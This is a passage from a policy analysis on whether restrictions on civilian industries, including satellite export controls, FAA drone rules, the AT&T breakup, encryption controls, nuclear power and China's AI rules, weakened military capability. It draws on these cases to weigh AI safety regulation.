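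If ITAR had been the main cause of the decline, the 2014 reform should have produced a clear recovery, but the evidence for one is mixed. American manufacturers won 11 of 17 commercial orders worldwide in 2015, according to Reuters' *Satellite industry revenue tops $208 billion in 2015*. But the Satellite Industry Association's *State of the Satellite Industry Report* recorded a 33% rise in American manufacturing revenue in 2013, before the reform took effect. In 2025 American firms built 83% of the commercially procured satellites launched but earned only 47% of manufacturing revenue, according to the association's *Affordability and Productivity Drive Historic Satellite Industry Growth* (2026). That revenue share is a little above the 2002–06 figure and far below the old 63%. Most of these American-built satellites were small ones that SpaceX made for its own Starlink network, which has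 little to do with exports.

Rockets are a useful comparison because they stayed on the munitions list throughout. American rockets' share of the international commercial launch market had fallen to 20% in 2002–06, a decline that the 2007 assessment attributed mainly to price. In 2025 American companies took 59% of commercial launch revenue. SpaceX made that possible, despite ITAR, with cheap, reusable rockets and large government contracts. However, the rules probably hurt rocket companies less than satellite makers, because a rocket company can serve a foreign customer without sending the rocket abroad.

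ITAR probably caused some of the fall in the American share, perhaps a quarter. A weak market, European competition and the unusual boom of the late 1990s account for most of the rest.

### What the Pentagon lost

Lower-tier suppliers had the strongest complaint about export rules. In the 2007 survey, makers of basic components spent the equivalent of almost 8% of their foreign sales on compliance, against about 1% for prime contractors. One component maker was leaving the space business because it had long made no profit there and some foreign customers refused to buy anything that needed an ITAR licence. About half of the lower-tier suppliers' sales went to American defence, so the Pentagon had an interest in their survival.

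Chao, who had co-chaired the CSIS group, said the space industry had several sole suppliers in its lower tiers. He said the US government now accounted for 90 to 95% of the industry's revenue, a figure that apparently excluded commercial services such as satellite television. The Pentagon would have to support such an industry at its own expense or help it sell abroad. His co-chair, Young (2009), said in *Record Testimony* that the controls had harmed national security and that much innovation came from the lower tiers.

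Other evidence is less alarming. Component makers sold only about 6% of their output abroad in 2006, so most of them would have lost little business even if their exports had fallen sharply. No company in the 2007 survey reported layoffs because of export controls, and employment in the industry rose 22% between 2003 and 2006. Research spending also rose. After interviewing people in the industry and reanalysing the survey data, Landry, an Air Force major, found no significant evidence that ITAR directly reduced innovation, though there might be secondary effects. Neither the survey nor Landry's study could count firms that had already closed.

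The controls were meant to protect military technology, but they also discouraged some companies from working with the military. Van Atta and colleagues found that some firms, particularly makers of advanced materials, avoided Pentagon research money because accepting it could bring their later commercial products under ITAR.

Young gave another example at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives in 2009. The Atlas V rocket, which launched many American military satellites, used a Russian engine because the people running the Atlas programme thought it was one of the best in the world. American rules made problems with the engine harder to solve, because if a launch went wrong, engineers in the U.S. could not discuss the problem with the engine's makers until they had a new licence.

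The Pentagon eventually agreed with the critics. The Departments of Defense and State concluded in their *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) that keeping ordinary satellites on the munitions list brought limited security benefits and weakened an industry the armed forces relied on. They still wanted strict controls on high-performance imaging and purely military satellites. They also warned that even ordinary satellites could give an inexperienced country basic military communications or a way to jam other satellites.

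These studies documented weaker suppliers and awkward cooperation with allies, which could reduce potential capability without visibly affecting forces in the field. None identified a military satellite that arrived late or performed worse because of lost commercial exports.

The controls may also have strengthened rivals. The law, meant to deny China launch business, barred Chinese rockets from carrying satellites with American parts, so some European firms built satellites without those parts. These satellites could use Chinese rockets, and China's launch bids could be as much as 40% below Western ones, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *United States Space Policy*. Young told the House hearing that Indian officials had called ITAR the best thing that ever happened to their space programme, though they may have been flattering their own engineers. Chao, however, thought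 the controls might have slowed some countries or raised their costs.

### Radar pictures

Licensing of commercial radar imagery more directly affected what the Pentagon could buy at home. Radar satellites can take pictures at night and through cloud. American companies needed a licence to operate one, and for years officials limited the sharpness of the images they could sell. One company got a radar licence in 1998 but never launched a satellite. The licence would have let it sell ordinary customers only much coarser images than the satellite could take.

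By the end of 2007, Germany, Italy and Canada all had radar satellites whose images were sold commercially. In 2009 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies the Pentagon with maps and imagery, arranged to buy radar images from foreign satellites. The American start-up Capella Space did not launch its first test satellite until 2018, the same year as the Finnish company Iceye.

The US government rewrote its rules in 2020 to restrict a company less if foreign competitors already sold similar images. In 2023 it dropped 39 more conditions, and the American company Umbra began offering radar images at 16-centimetre resolution. By then the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, had signed study contracts with newer American radar firms and with the US subsidiaries of Airbus and Iceye.

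The limits probably helped to delay an American commercial radar satellite industry, but so did the expense of satellites. The early European and Canadian ones relied on heavy government funding, and start-ups could enter only once small satellites became cheap. The American armed forces always had secret radar satellites and could buy extra images from allies. The delay therefore left them with somewhat fewer images and less choice, and perhaps less competition on price.

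### Drones: the ban on business flights

The drone rules restricted use within the United States. In 2007 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced that anyone flying a drone for business needed its approval, which it almost never gave. Hobbyists could keep flying under the old guidelines for model aircraft. A farmer could therefore fly a small drone over a field for fun, but needed approval to check the crops with it. The FAA tried to fine one photographer $10,000 for a flight over the University of Virginia.

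In September 2014 the agency exempted six film and television companies, and over the next two years it granted thousands more exemptions. A general rule that took effect in August 2016 let people who passed a written test fly drones under 55 pounds for business, normally by day and within sight.

The drone industry had predicted heavy losses. Its trade association calculated in 2013 that every year of delay would cost the American economy more than $10 billion. In March 2015 Amazon told a Senate subcommittee that the FAA had taken so long to approve tests of one delivery drone that the model was already obsolete. Amazon was testing newer models abroad.

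Meanwhile DJI came to dominate the drone market. It had released its Phantom, a small ready-to-fly drone, in January 2013 for $679. In 2018 the research firm Skylogic put DJI's share of drone sales at 74%, with its nearest competitor at about 5%. Later estimates of its share of the American market range from a little over half to about 90%, depending on the year and the type of drone.

### Why DJI won

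The FAA's rules gave DJI no direct advantage in the United States, although they coincided with its rise, because they restricted flights regardless of who had made the drone. An American farmer or surveyor faced the same limits on flying a DJI drone for business as on flying an American one. Hobby flying was legal throughout, and DJI's Phantom was a hobby product.

The most promising American competitor, 3D Robotics of Berkeley, also failed in the hobby market. It released its Solo drone in 2015, but the camera mount arrived late and early units had GPS faults. DJI launched a strong rival and cut its prices. *Forbes* reported in 2016 that 3D Robotics had spent nearly $100 million of investors' money, and by then the company had stopped making drones and switched to software. The camera company GoPro entered the market after the 2016 rule, recalled its first drone within weeks of release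 because some units lost power in flight, and left the market in 2018.

France legalised many commercial drone flights in 2012, four years before the general American rule, but this did not keep Parrot, a French company and one of the world's best-known drone makers, from losing to DJI. In early 2017 Parrot announced that it would cut about a third of the jobs in its drone business. The comparison with the United States is imperfect, because French rules differed from the later American ones and France is a smaller market.

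DJI's largest advantage was probably its location in Shenzhen, the centre of smartphone manufacturing. Small drones use much the same cameras, batteries, motion sensors and radio chips as smartphones, so DJI could have a new part made nearby, test it within days and then produce it in large numbers. American officials also suspected unfair pricing. Ellen Lord, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said in 2019 that the United States had little small-drone industry because DJI had dumped cheap quadcopters on the market.

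Even so, the FAA's rule was probably a small cause of DJI's dominance. Business customers will pay more than hobbyists for reliability and good sensors, and an American company might have competed with DJI on those. Without the rule, an earlier market for crop surveys and roof inspections could have kept one or two American firms in business long enough to improve. But it would not have given them Shenzhen's suppliers or DJI's prices, so American firms might well have lost anyway.

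### The military shortage

The restrictions on small drones, unlike those on satellites, clearly deprived the armed forces of something they wanted. American units had bought DJI drones because they were cheap and worked well. The Army told them to stop in 2017, citing security weaknesses, and Congress barred the Pentagon from buying Chinese drones in the defence act for fiscal 2020.

The Pentagon approved a first group of replacement drones from five American and French companies in 2020. An Interior Department memo later estimated that approved models cost 8 to 14 times as much as the drones the department had been using. Drones from the American firm Skydio did poorly in Ukraine, where Russian jamming disrupted them, while Ukrainian troops used DJI models in large numbers. In October 2024 China sanctioned Skydio, which bought its batteries there, and the company had to ration batteries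 to one per drone.

The FAA's business rule did not bind the armed forces, which could fly their own drones in military airspace. Since the 2000s they had flown the American-made Raven, a small hand-launched drone that cost tens of thousands of dollars. So the military effectively had a defence exemption and a domestic supplier, but it still did not get drones at anything like DJI's price. Military orders on that scale did not create the mass production that a civilian market can support, which is good evidence for one part of the spin-on thesis.

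The drone case is weaker evidence that the rule caused the shortage. The Pentagon could have ordered cheap drones in large numbers at any time, but for years it bought few and set stricter requirements than a commercial customer would. Its own ban on Chinese drones, whatever its security merits, removed the cheapest supply before a replacement existed.

An executive order of June 2025 directed the FAA to enable routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight and directed agencies to favour American-made drones. The FAA proposed a rule for such flights that August. In July, Defense Secretary Hegseth cancelled several of the Pentagon's own restrictions on buying drones and told the services to treat small drones more like ammunition than aircraft. The Pentagon then planned to buy about 30,000 attack drones at about $5,000 each in a first round, and later to reduce the price to $2,300.

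In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which must approve radio equipment before it goes on sale, stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones, though owners could keep flying the ones they had. American farmers and police forces will probably pay more as a result, or make do with older drones. Supporters of the measure hope that orders from these buyers will give American factories the volume they lack, and so strengthen the armed forces.

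### Comparison with AI safety rules

AI safety rules could affect the armed forces in some of the same ways. A supplier that loses civilian revenue may invest less, and small suppliers may find compliance harder than large ones do. Delays can also do more harm than refusals. A three-month test before a model goes on sale would matter more to a company whose models stay competitive for six months than to one whose products last for years, just as a three-month wait for a licence mattered more for a connector than for a whole satellite.

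The satellite law, however, was an export control. American customers, including the Pentagon, could still buy the same satellites, but the law gave foreign buyers a reason to prefer non-American suppliers. A safety rule covering every AI model sold in the United States would apply equally to Chinese and European developers that wanted American customers. Like the FAA's rule, it would give foreign firms no direct advantage in the American market. They could still gain in other markets if American firms delayed their releases worldwide.

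The FAA went much further than most proposals for AI, since it kept nearly all businesses from using drones. The closest equivalent would be a law requiring companies to get federal permission before their staff could use a chatbot at work. Yet drone makers could still design better drones and sell them to hobbyists or abroad. A pause on AI training would keep developers from building better models at all, so neither the satellite nor the drone case is a good guide to how much harm a pause would do.

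The satellite law was also unusually hard to correct. Congress had written the munitions classification into statute, so officials could not relax it as the technology spread and foreign suppliers appeared. The president could move nearly every other dual-use product to a looser list without a new law. The radar rules, which an agency could rewrite, changed faster once foreign firms were selling sharp images. A badly drawn AI rule would probably do less lasting harm if an agency could revise it each year than if correcting it took fourteen years and an act of Congress, as it did for satellites.

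## Restricted industries: telephones, encryption and nuclear power

In the satellite and drone cases, the military complained mostly after the rules had taken effect. When the US government sought to break up the telephone company AT&T, the Pentagon put its prediction in writing more than two years before the breakup, so it is easier to compare with what happened.

### The Pentagon and AT&T

In the 1970s, AT&T and its subsidiaries, known together as the Bell System, provided more than 85% of American local telephone service and about the same share of long-distance service. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) reports that AT&T's manufacturing arm, Western Electric, also had 82% of the market for telephone equipment. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, alleging that it shut out competitors by refusing to connect their equipment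 and long-distance lines to its local networks.

The Pentagon used the same network to command its nuclear forces. In February 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the Justice Department not to accept any break-up that would disrupt the network, and in April his deputy asked for the case to be dropped. The Pentagon gave its fullest statement of its reasons in a June 1981 paper, quoted in Bolling (1983), *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust*. It argued that one regulated company could prepare for emergencies and restore service quickly because it planned, built and ran the network. It did not believe separate companies could do the same through contracts. It predicted that a break-up would have "a serious short-term effect, and a lethal long-term effect", because joint planning would eventually almost cease.

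In *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co.* (1981), Judge Harold Greene of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the Pentagon's paper relied almost entirely on AT&T for its technical content, and that nobody at the Pentagon's communications agency seemed to have the skills to check it. He therefore gave the paper less weight, but accepted that the Pentagon had held the same opinion since at least 1956 and would have expressed it without AT&T's help. Greene later cited evidence that AT&T had prepared a 1953 letter in which the defence secretary of the time urged the Justice Department to drop an earlier case against the company.

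Under the settlement of January 1982, AT&T gave up its 22 local operating companies but kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and its research arm, Bell Laboratories. The local companies had to create a single point of contact for national-security needs and emergencies. The Pentagon complained that the settlement gave this point of contact no definite resources or authority, and Greene called these concerns legitimate.

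In 1982 President Reagan set up a committee of telecommunications executives to advise him on national security. When the break-up of AT&T took effect in January 1984, a national coordinating centre opened where staff from competing companies worked with officials to restore service after disasters. In the 1990s the government added a system that gives emergency calls priority when public networks are crowded.

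The predicted lethal effect did not appear. But the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, warned in *Growing Vulnerability of the Public Switched Networks* (1989) that telephone networks were becoming easier to disable. Companies were sending more traffic through fewer switches and fibre-optic cables, and relying more on complex software. Competition gave them a reason to cut spare capacity, but a monopoly would probably have adopted fibre and digital switches too. Central control also had risks. In January 1990 a software fault in AT&T's long-distance network blocked about half of its calls for nine hours.

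Nobody can check the most serious part of the prediction, because the network never had to carry orders during a nuclear war. The Pentagon also planned to spend $18 billion between 1983 and 1988 to strengthen its critical command links, so the break-up was not the only influence on them. Bolling, an Army colonel with long experience of military communications, expected more ordinary problems. He thought the Pentagon would need more people and money to do the planning and coordination that AT&T had done, and would have to deal with several suppliers when something failed. This seems likely to have happened, but a large defence budget could absorb the extra expense and effort.

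### Innovation after the two AT&T cases

The break-up might also have hurt the armed forces by weakening Bell Laboratories, where the transistor was invented. Watzinger and Schnitzer tested the effect on innovation by comparing patents in technologies where Bell had been active with those in similar technologies where it had not. After the break-up, American patenting in Bell's fields rose by 19% (95% confidence interval 7 to 31%) relative to the others, or about 1,065 patents a year.

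Bell's patenting fell by about 24%, or 107 patents a year, though it produced no fewer top inventions. Other companies' patenting rose by more than Bell's fell. They were more likely to find customers because the Bell companies bought 58% of their equipment from Western Electric in 1986, down from 92% in 1982. Research spending in the industry also rose, so the increase in patents probably didn't come only from firms patenting inventions they would once have kept secret. But patents are a poor measure of basic research, and the main estimates stop in 1990, too early to show a slow decline at Bell Laboratories.

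The earlier case against AT&T was more closely connected to military technology. The government sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from the rest of the company, but intense lobbying by the Pentagon helped prevent that. The decree that settled the case in 1956 instead made AT&T license all its existing patents for free and kept it out of other industries. This opened 7,820 patents, about 1.3% of all unexpired US patents, to anyone.

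*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's, a sign that they built on its work. Citations rose by 17%, or about 1,000 in all, over the next five years. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6% among large, old companies. It occurred entirely outside telecommunications equipment, probably because AT&T still controlled the customers in that market. The published version (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) also found a lasting rise in innovation only outside telecommunications.

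The transistor was one of the technologies that spread faster. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, said the antitrust suit had allowed independent chipmakers "to really get started". Within a decade, such firms were supplying chips for the Minuteman II missile. The decree therefore probably helped the armed forces by giving them more and better suppliers, even though it constrained the country's leading technology company. This is good evidence that not every constraint weakens the military. It is much weaker evidence about safety rules, because a testing requirement can only delay technology, not spread it as the decree did by giving away a firm's inventions.

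### Encryption: one kind of security against another

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American intelligence agencies depended on reading foreign messages, and the government used export controls to slow the spread of strong encryption. In the early 1990s companies could sell encryption of any strength within the United States, but they could export mass-market software easily only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. Stronger products generally needed a State Department licence.

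Each bit added to an encryption key doubles the number of possible keys. By 1996 someone had used a single workstation to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in about a week. The 56-bit standard that many banks used had 65,536 times as many keys, so the same machine would have needed more than 1,200 years to try them all. But computers were improving quickly, and a rich government could use many of them at once.

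American export controls somewhat slowed the use of encryption abroad, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Few foreign companies sold general-purpose software with encryption built in, and more than half of the world's sales of information technology came from the United States. But the controls could not affect the encryption that major powers made for themselves. Few people used encryption in the United States either, so a lack of interest may explain some of the low use elsewhere. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a later history, describes the controls of the early 1990s as increasingly ineffective.

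The council also found that the controls harmed security at home. Many American companies sold the same software everywhere, so they weakened the encryption for American customers too, although no law required them to. In one case, intruders copied files from a multinational company's customer-support office in China. Encryption would have limited the damage, but the export rules had made it hard to install because a Chinese company owned the site. The council considered it a matter of national security to protect banks, power grids and telephone networks, as well as the government's own information.

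The committee recommended relaxing the controls gradually and keeping some of them, to give intelligence agencies time to adjust. It expected the agencies to lose some access to foreign messages in any case. Thirteen of its sixteen members had security clearances, and those thirteen concluded that the broad policy could be decided without secret details. But without those details, outsiders cannot tell how much intelligence the controls preserved, or whether that intelligence was worth the harm the controls caused.

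The council feared that foreign companies would take the market if the rules stayed too strict. By 2000 the Clinton administration had relaxed them, according to *Regulating Contested Reality* in Technology's Stories, and American firms still led the world in software. The council may have overestimated the danger, or the government may have relaxed the rules in time to avert it.

Some of the damage from the export rules was discovered only in 2015. In the 1990s, engineers had given the web's main security protocol an "export mode" with weak keys so that companies could legally export products that used it. Many websites still supported such keys long after the rules changed. *FREAK Attack* (2015), from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, traces a newly discovered flaw to that mode. An attacker who could intercept a connection might trick the user's software and the website into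 using a weak key, then break it and read the traffic.

The second flaw, Logjam, came from a similar concession to the export rules. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) found that it affected 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular websites. *A history of backdoors* (2015) reports that FREAK and Logjam together affected nearly a third of secure websites, including those of the FBI and the National Security Agency.

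David Adrian, one of the researchers who found Logjam, concluded in *A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography* (2016) that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the export rules. He also blamed mistakes in the protocol and in the software that implemented it.

The military consequences seem to have been small. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, said in AFP's *Newly found online security flaw stems from 1990s* (2015) that the flaw on the National Security Agency's public website was not a big problem in itself, because the agency did not distribute state secrets there. The armed forces had their own encryption for classified messages, and nobody has publicly shown that an adversary used either flaw against them. The flaws mainly endangered civilians, businesses and officials using ordinary websites.

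Intelligence agencies also seem to have kept some access after the government relaxed the export controls. Adrian and colleagues found that leaked documents were consistent with the National Security Agency having learned to break some much longer keys with a very large amount of computation. If so, relaxing the controls harmed intelligence gathering less than their supporters feared.

AI export rules could have a similar side effect. A developer that had to weaken the security features of its models for foreign customers might sell the weaker version at home to save money, and Pentagon contractors might then use it.

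### Nuclear power: an industry stops and a navy continues

Civilian nuclear power in the United States began largely as a spin-off from the Navy's submarine program. The Navy's first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, went to sea in 1955. The first full-scale American civilian plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, opened in 1957 with a reactor developed under the Navy's reactor chief, Hyman Rickover. Utilities ordered many reactors in the early 1970s, but they eventually cancelled every one they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and they ordered no more for about thirty years after 1978.

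Safety rules only partly explain the collapse in reactor orders, which began before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Electricity demand grew more slowly after the oil shock of 1973, interest rates rose and many projects ran far over budget. Regulators added to the delays and expense, sometimes by changing requirements while a plant was under construction, but it is hard to separate their contribution from the effects of poor management and high borrowing costs.

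The nuclear navy did not need a growing civilian industry to keep adding submarines into the 1990s. It commissioned 62 *Los Angeles*-class attack submarines between 1976 and 1996, and 18 larger *Ohio*-class missile submarines between 1981 and 1997. Its reactor programme had its own budget, laboratories, training schools and contractors. Its reactors used highly enriched uranium in compact cores that could run for many years, while civilian power plants used low-enriched fuel and replaced part of it every year or two.

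Nuclear power had the longest halt in civilian orders of these cases, and the Navy still got its ships. But the Navy had never depended much on civilian reactor designs, and the Pentagon has no programme for training frontier AI models comparable to the Navy's reactor programme.

The supply of enriched uranium later came under strain. The United States stopped producing highly enriched uranium for naval fuel in the early 1990s and has since used existing stocks, including material from retired warheads. The last large enrichment plant using American technology, at Paducah in Kentucky, closed in 2013. The European company Urenco runs another plant in New Mexico, but international agreements limit its uranium to peaceful uses.

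The military also needs uranium free of such limits to make tritium, a radioactive gas used in nuclear warheads. Tritium decays, so the government has to keep replacing it, and the military depends on a civilian power reactor in Tennessee to produce it.

In *The U.S. Nuclear Energy Enterprise* (2017), the Energy Futures Initiative, a research group founded by former energy secretary Ernest Moniz, argued that the decline of civilian nuclear power threatened national security because the Navy and civilian plants draw on many of the same suppliers and skills. The group also warned that the Navy would eventually need new highly enriched uranium, which the country had no wholly domestic means of producing.

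The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the uranium problem in 2014 and 2018. Officials expected existing stocks to supply tritium production until around 2040 and the Navy's fuel until around 2060. In 2018 the office asked the government to define the purpose of a new enrichment plant more clearly and to improve its cost estimates, which ran to billions of dollars. The loss is one of potential capability, because submarines at sea have fuel but the country would need years to start making more.

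Safety rules on power plants had little to do with the closure at Paducah. The plant's technology dated from the 1950s and used far more electricity than its foreign competitors' centrifuges. From 1993 to 2013, American utilities also bought large amounts of fuel made from dismantled Russian warheads. More civilian reactors would have increased demand for enriched uranium, but utilities could have met that demand with cheap imports.

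Shortages of skilled labour are already affecting the fleet. In the early 2020s the Navy wanted two new attack submarines a year, but shipyards were building only a little over one. Government audits describe too few experienced workers and a heavy reliance on single suppliers. The Navy caused much of this itself by sharply cutting submarine orders after the Cold War, which led many suppliers to leave the business.

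A healthier civilian nuclear industry might have kept some makers of pumps, valves and heavy forgings in business, but it would also have competed with the shipyards for welders and engineers. Many civilian reactor operators trained in the Navy, so in that job the civilian industry takes more skilled people from the military than it supplies.

### The five cases compared

The shortage of cheap drones showed that a separate military programme protects the armed forces only if it can supply what they need at a price they will pay. In the table, "loss" means loss to the armed forces, and the last column gives the confidence that the rule caused that loss.

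| Case | Type of rule | Separate military programme | Size of loss | Confidence in the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Export control | Yes, but with shared suppliers | Some weaker suppliers; no known delay to a military satellite | Moderate |
| Drones | Near-ban on business flights | Yes, but small and expensive | Serious shortage of cheap drones | Low |
| Telephones | Break-up of a monopoly | Partial; relied on AT&T's network | Probably extra coordination costs | High for these costs |
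| Encryption | Export control | Yes | No public measure; probably small | High for weaker civilian security, low for military harm |
| Nuclear power | Safety rules, alongside market causes | Yes | No clear loss for decades; later strain in uranium and labour | Low |

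## China: military-civil fusion, AI rules and chip controls

The restrictions considered so far were mostly American rules on American industries, but China provides other kinds of evidence. Its government has spent decades trying to move civilian technology into the armed forces, and it makes AI companies pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public. Since October 2022, Chinese companies have also faced American controls that aim to weaken China's military by limiting its civilian computing. If the spin-on thesis is right, the Chinese military should gain from a strong civilian industry and lose when anyone restricts it.

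### Fusion in policy and in practice

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to also produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping later made it a national strategy. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) reports that Chinese leaders expect closer ties to let the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, draw on civilian technology and resources. They also expect that opening military contracts to civilian bidders will force the state-owned arms makers to compete. The government's tools include investment funds, industrial parks, university laboratories and public platforms where the PLA advertises some of its contracts.

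Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai called fusion "primarily aspirational" in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They found a wide gap between policy and practice. Chinese experts estimated that the share of the country's private high-tech firms doing defence work rose from less than 1% in 2010 to 2% in 2019, mainly in auxiliary roles. In 2016 only about 1,000 private firms held the certificate they needed to develop or make advanced weapons. More than 35 fusion funds had announced a total of over $68.5 billion, but some apparently did not raise or spend all the money, and some may have passed money back to the state-owned arms makers.

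Private firms had good reasons to avoid military work. Commercial work often paid better, licensing and secrecy requirements were hard to meet, and state-owned companies kept their monopolies on major weapons. Companies with foreign investors could not get the necessary licences, which excluded many of China's best-known technology firms.

American officials often described a much tighter system. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, said in 2020 that Chinese law compelled companies to share technology with the military. Kania and Laskai found no such law, and a draft law on fusion had made little progress since 2018. The Communist Party can pressure companies without a law, but they sometimes resist. When the internet regulator demanded user data from Didi, the ride-hailing firm first stalled and then printed the data on paper. Chinese experts thought the United States had the highest level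 of fusion in the world.

This history counts against the strongest reading of the spin-on thesis. In the 2010s China had some of the world's largest internet companies, but its armed forces still bought mostly from the same state-owned firms. The PLA needed a capable civilian industry and also a way to buy from it. However, Kania and Laskai wrote before the current generation of AI models, and they thought fusion was making some progress in drones, robotics and small satellites. Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, urged a congressional commission to take fusion seriously and suggested that it could matter most in new fields such as AI.

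### Who sells AI to the PLA

McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They defined "AI-related" broadly, so the sample includes drones and virtual-reality training as well as language models. Of the 1,560 organisations that won a contract, they studied the 338 that won at least two.

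| Type of supplier | Suppliers | Contracts won | Total value ($ million) | Average value ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | about 410 | 242.9 | 747,000 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | 43.4 | 161,000 |
| Firms reporting no state ownership | 243 | 764 | 100.8 | 170,000 |

The values cover only contracts with a published price, and the figure of 410 is an estimate from the study's averages.

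Established defence suppliers still led, with state-owned companies and defence-linked research institutions making up eleven of the fifteen top winners. China Electronics Technology Group alone won 90 contracts. But firms that reported no state ownership won nearly half of the contracts that went to these 338 suppliers, and about a quarter of the money. Two-thirds of these firms were founded after 2010. They won 61% of the contracts for which they are known to have bid, almost the same rate as state-owned companies. The true rates are lower and may differ more, because the notices list only the three most competitive bids.

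About one in seven contracts (224) went to research institutions that were part of neither the Chinese Academy of Sciences nor the seven universities closest to the military. Most of these institutions were civilian universities. East China Normal University, which an Australian tracker of military links had rated "low risk", won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles navigate.

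Sichuan Tengden, a firm in the private group, sold the PLA a complete military drone, the TB-001, which has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. The PLA had historically bought such systems only from state-owned companies. But "private" can be a loose term in China. Tengden's founder had been a senior engineer at a state-owned aircraft design institute, and two regional governments invested in the firm.

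These results don't contradict the 2% estimate from 2019, since 243 firms are a tiny fraction of China's high-tech companies. Contracts with published values also totalled only $535.5 million over two years, while China's military spends several hundred billion dollars a year. The sample leaves out classified purchases, and the researchers did not categorise organisations that won only one contract, which together received well over a thousand. McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether fusion policy caused the private firms' success or these firms simply grew along with China's technology industry.

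### DeepSeek and Qwen in uniform

Language models are the clearest case of the PLA seeking Chinese civilian firms' best technology. DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released its R1 model in January 2025. McFaul and Bresnick report in an April 2026 article, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, that by March 2025 a military unit in Anhui province wanted a training ground for cyber operations that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack". Other units asked for DeepSeek to translate documents, analyse flight paths, produce propaganda or control groups of unmanned vehicles.

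*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) used procurement records to show that private companies won most of the contracts to build such tools. At first the PLA seemed much less interested in Qwen, Alibaba's model family, than in DeepSeek. A Reuters review carried by the Taipei Times (2025) found a dozen tenders that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen.

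By 2026 the PLA wanted a wider choice of AI models. In January it sought servers for a command system that could work with both Qwen and DeepSeek. In May it asked for four Chinese model families, including Moonshot's Kimi, to run on an internal network without internet access. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) took these details from a report that two US House committees published in November. The committees also said that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence unit had repeatedly visited Zhipu, another leading AI developer. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

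Fusion policy may have had little to do with this. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, so the PLA can download them as easily as an American company can. Airbnb told the House investigators that it used customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support and had paid no Chinese developer for them.

Procurement notices show what the PLA wanted, which may be very different from what it can do. The House committees identified no live operation that used DeepSeek. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024 and found none for a major weapon system. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of a few months, which suggests they were for experiments. Experts at a PLA artillery and air-defence academy thought DeepSeek's R1 was too large for small unmanned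 vehicles and found that another DeepSeek model sometimes chose targets too aggressively.

The short deadlines could still matter for the spin-on thesis. If PLA units really can start using a commercial model within six months of asking for it, a delay to Chinese civilian AI would affect Chinese forces fairly soon.

### Security assessments for public AI

Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file with its internet regulator. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers are to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable, judged partly by political criteria.

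More than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. In an opinion article, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue from this that review before release "can coexist with a fast-moving industry". They are right, but the industry might have moved even faster without the review.

The rules probably delayed some products. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until the end of August, about two weeks after the rules took effect. Baidu gave selected users access in the meantime and could keep improving the model, so the wait delayed the public release much more than the development. Since then, Chinese companies have released new models so often that any remaining delay is hard to see from outside.

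For the armed forces, the scope of the rules matters more than their strictness. They cover AI services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop or use AI without offering it to the public. This in effect gives defence a broad exemption, so a PLA laboratory can run a model that no regulator has assessed. Military demand for AI has grown under these rules. The PLA awarded 1,039 AI-related contracts from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of about a fifth.

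That growth is weak evidence that the rules did the PLA no harm, because greater military spending could have hidden a loss of quality or choice. The rules also differ from most American safety proposals, because much of the Chinese assessment covers a model's output on politics and other sensitive subjects. Testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon might take more or less time than the Chinese assessment, and China's experience is of little use in predicting which.

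China's state media present the country's record as a success for both regulation and AI development. In the *Global Times* article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) describes the two as advancing in parallel, which is accurate at least about the timing.

### The technology crackdown

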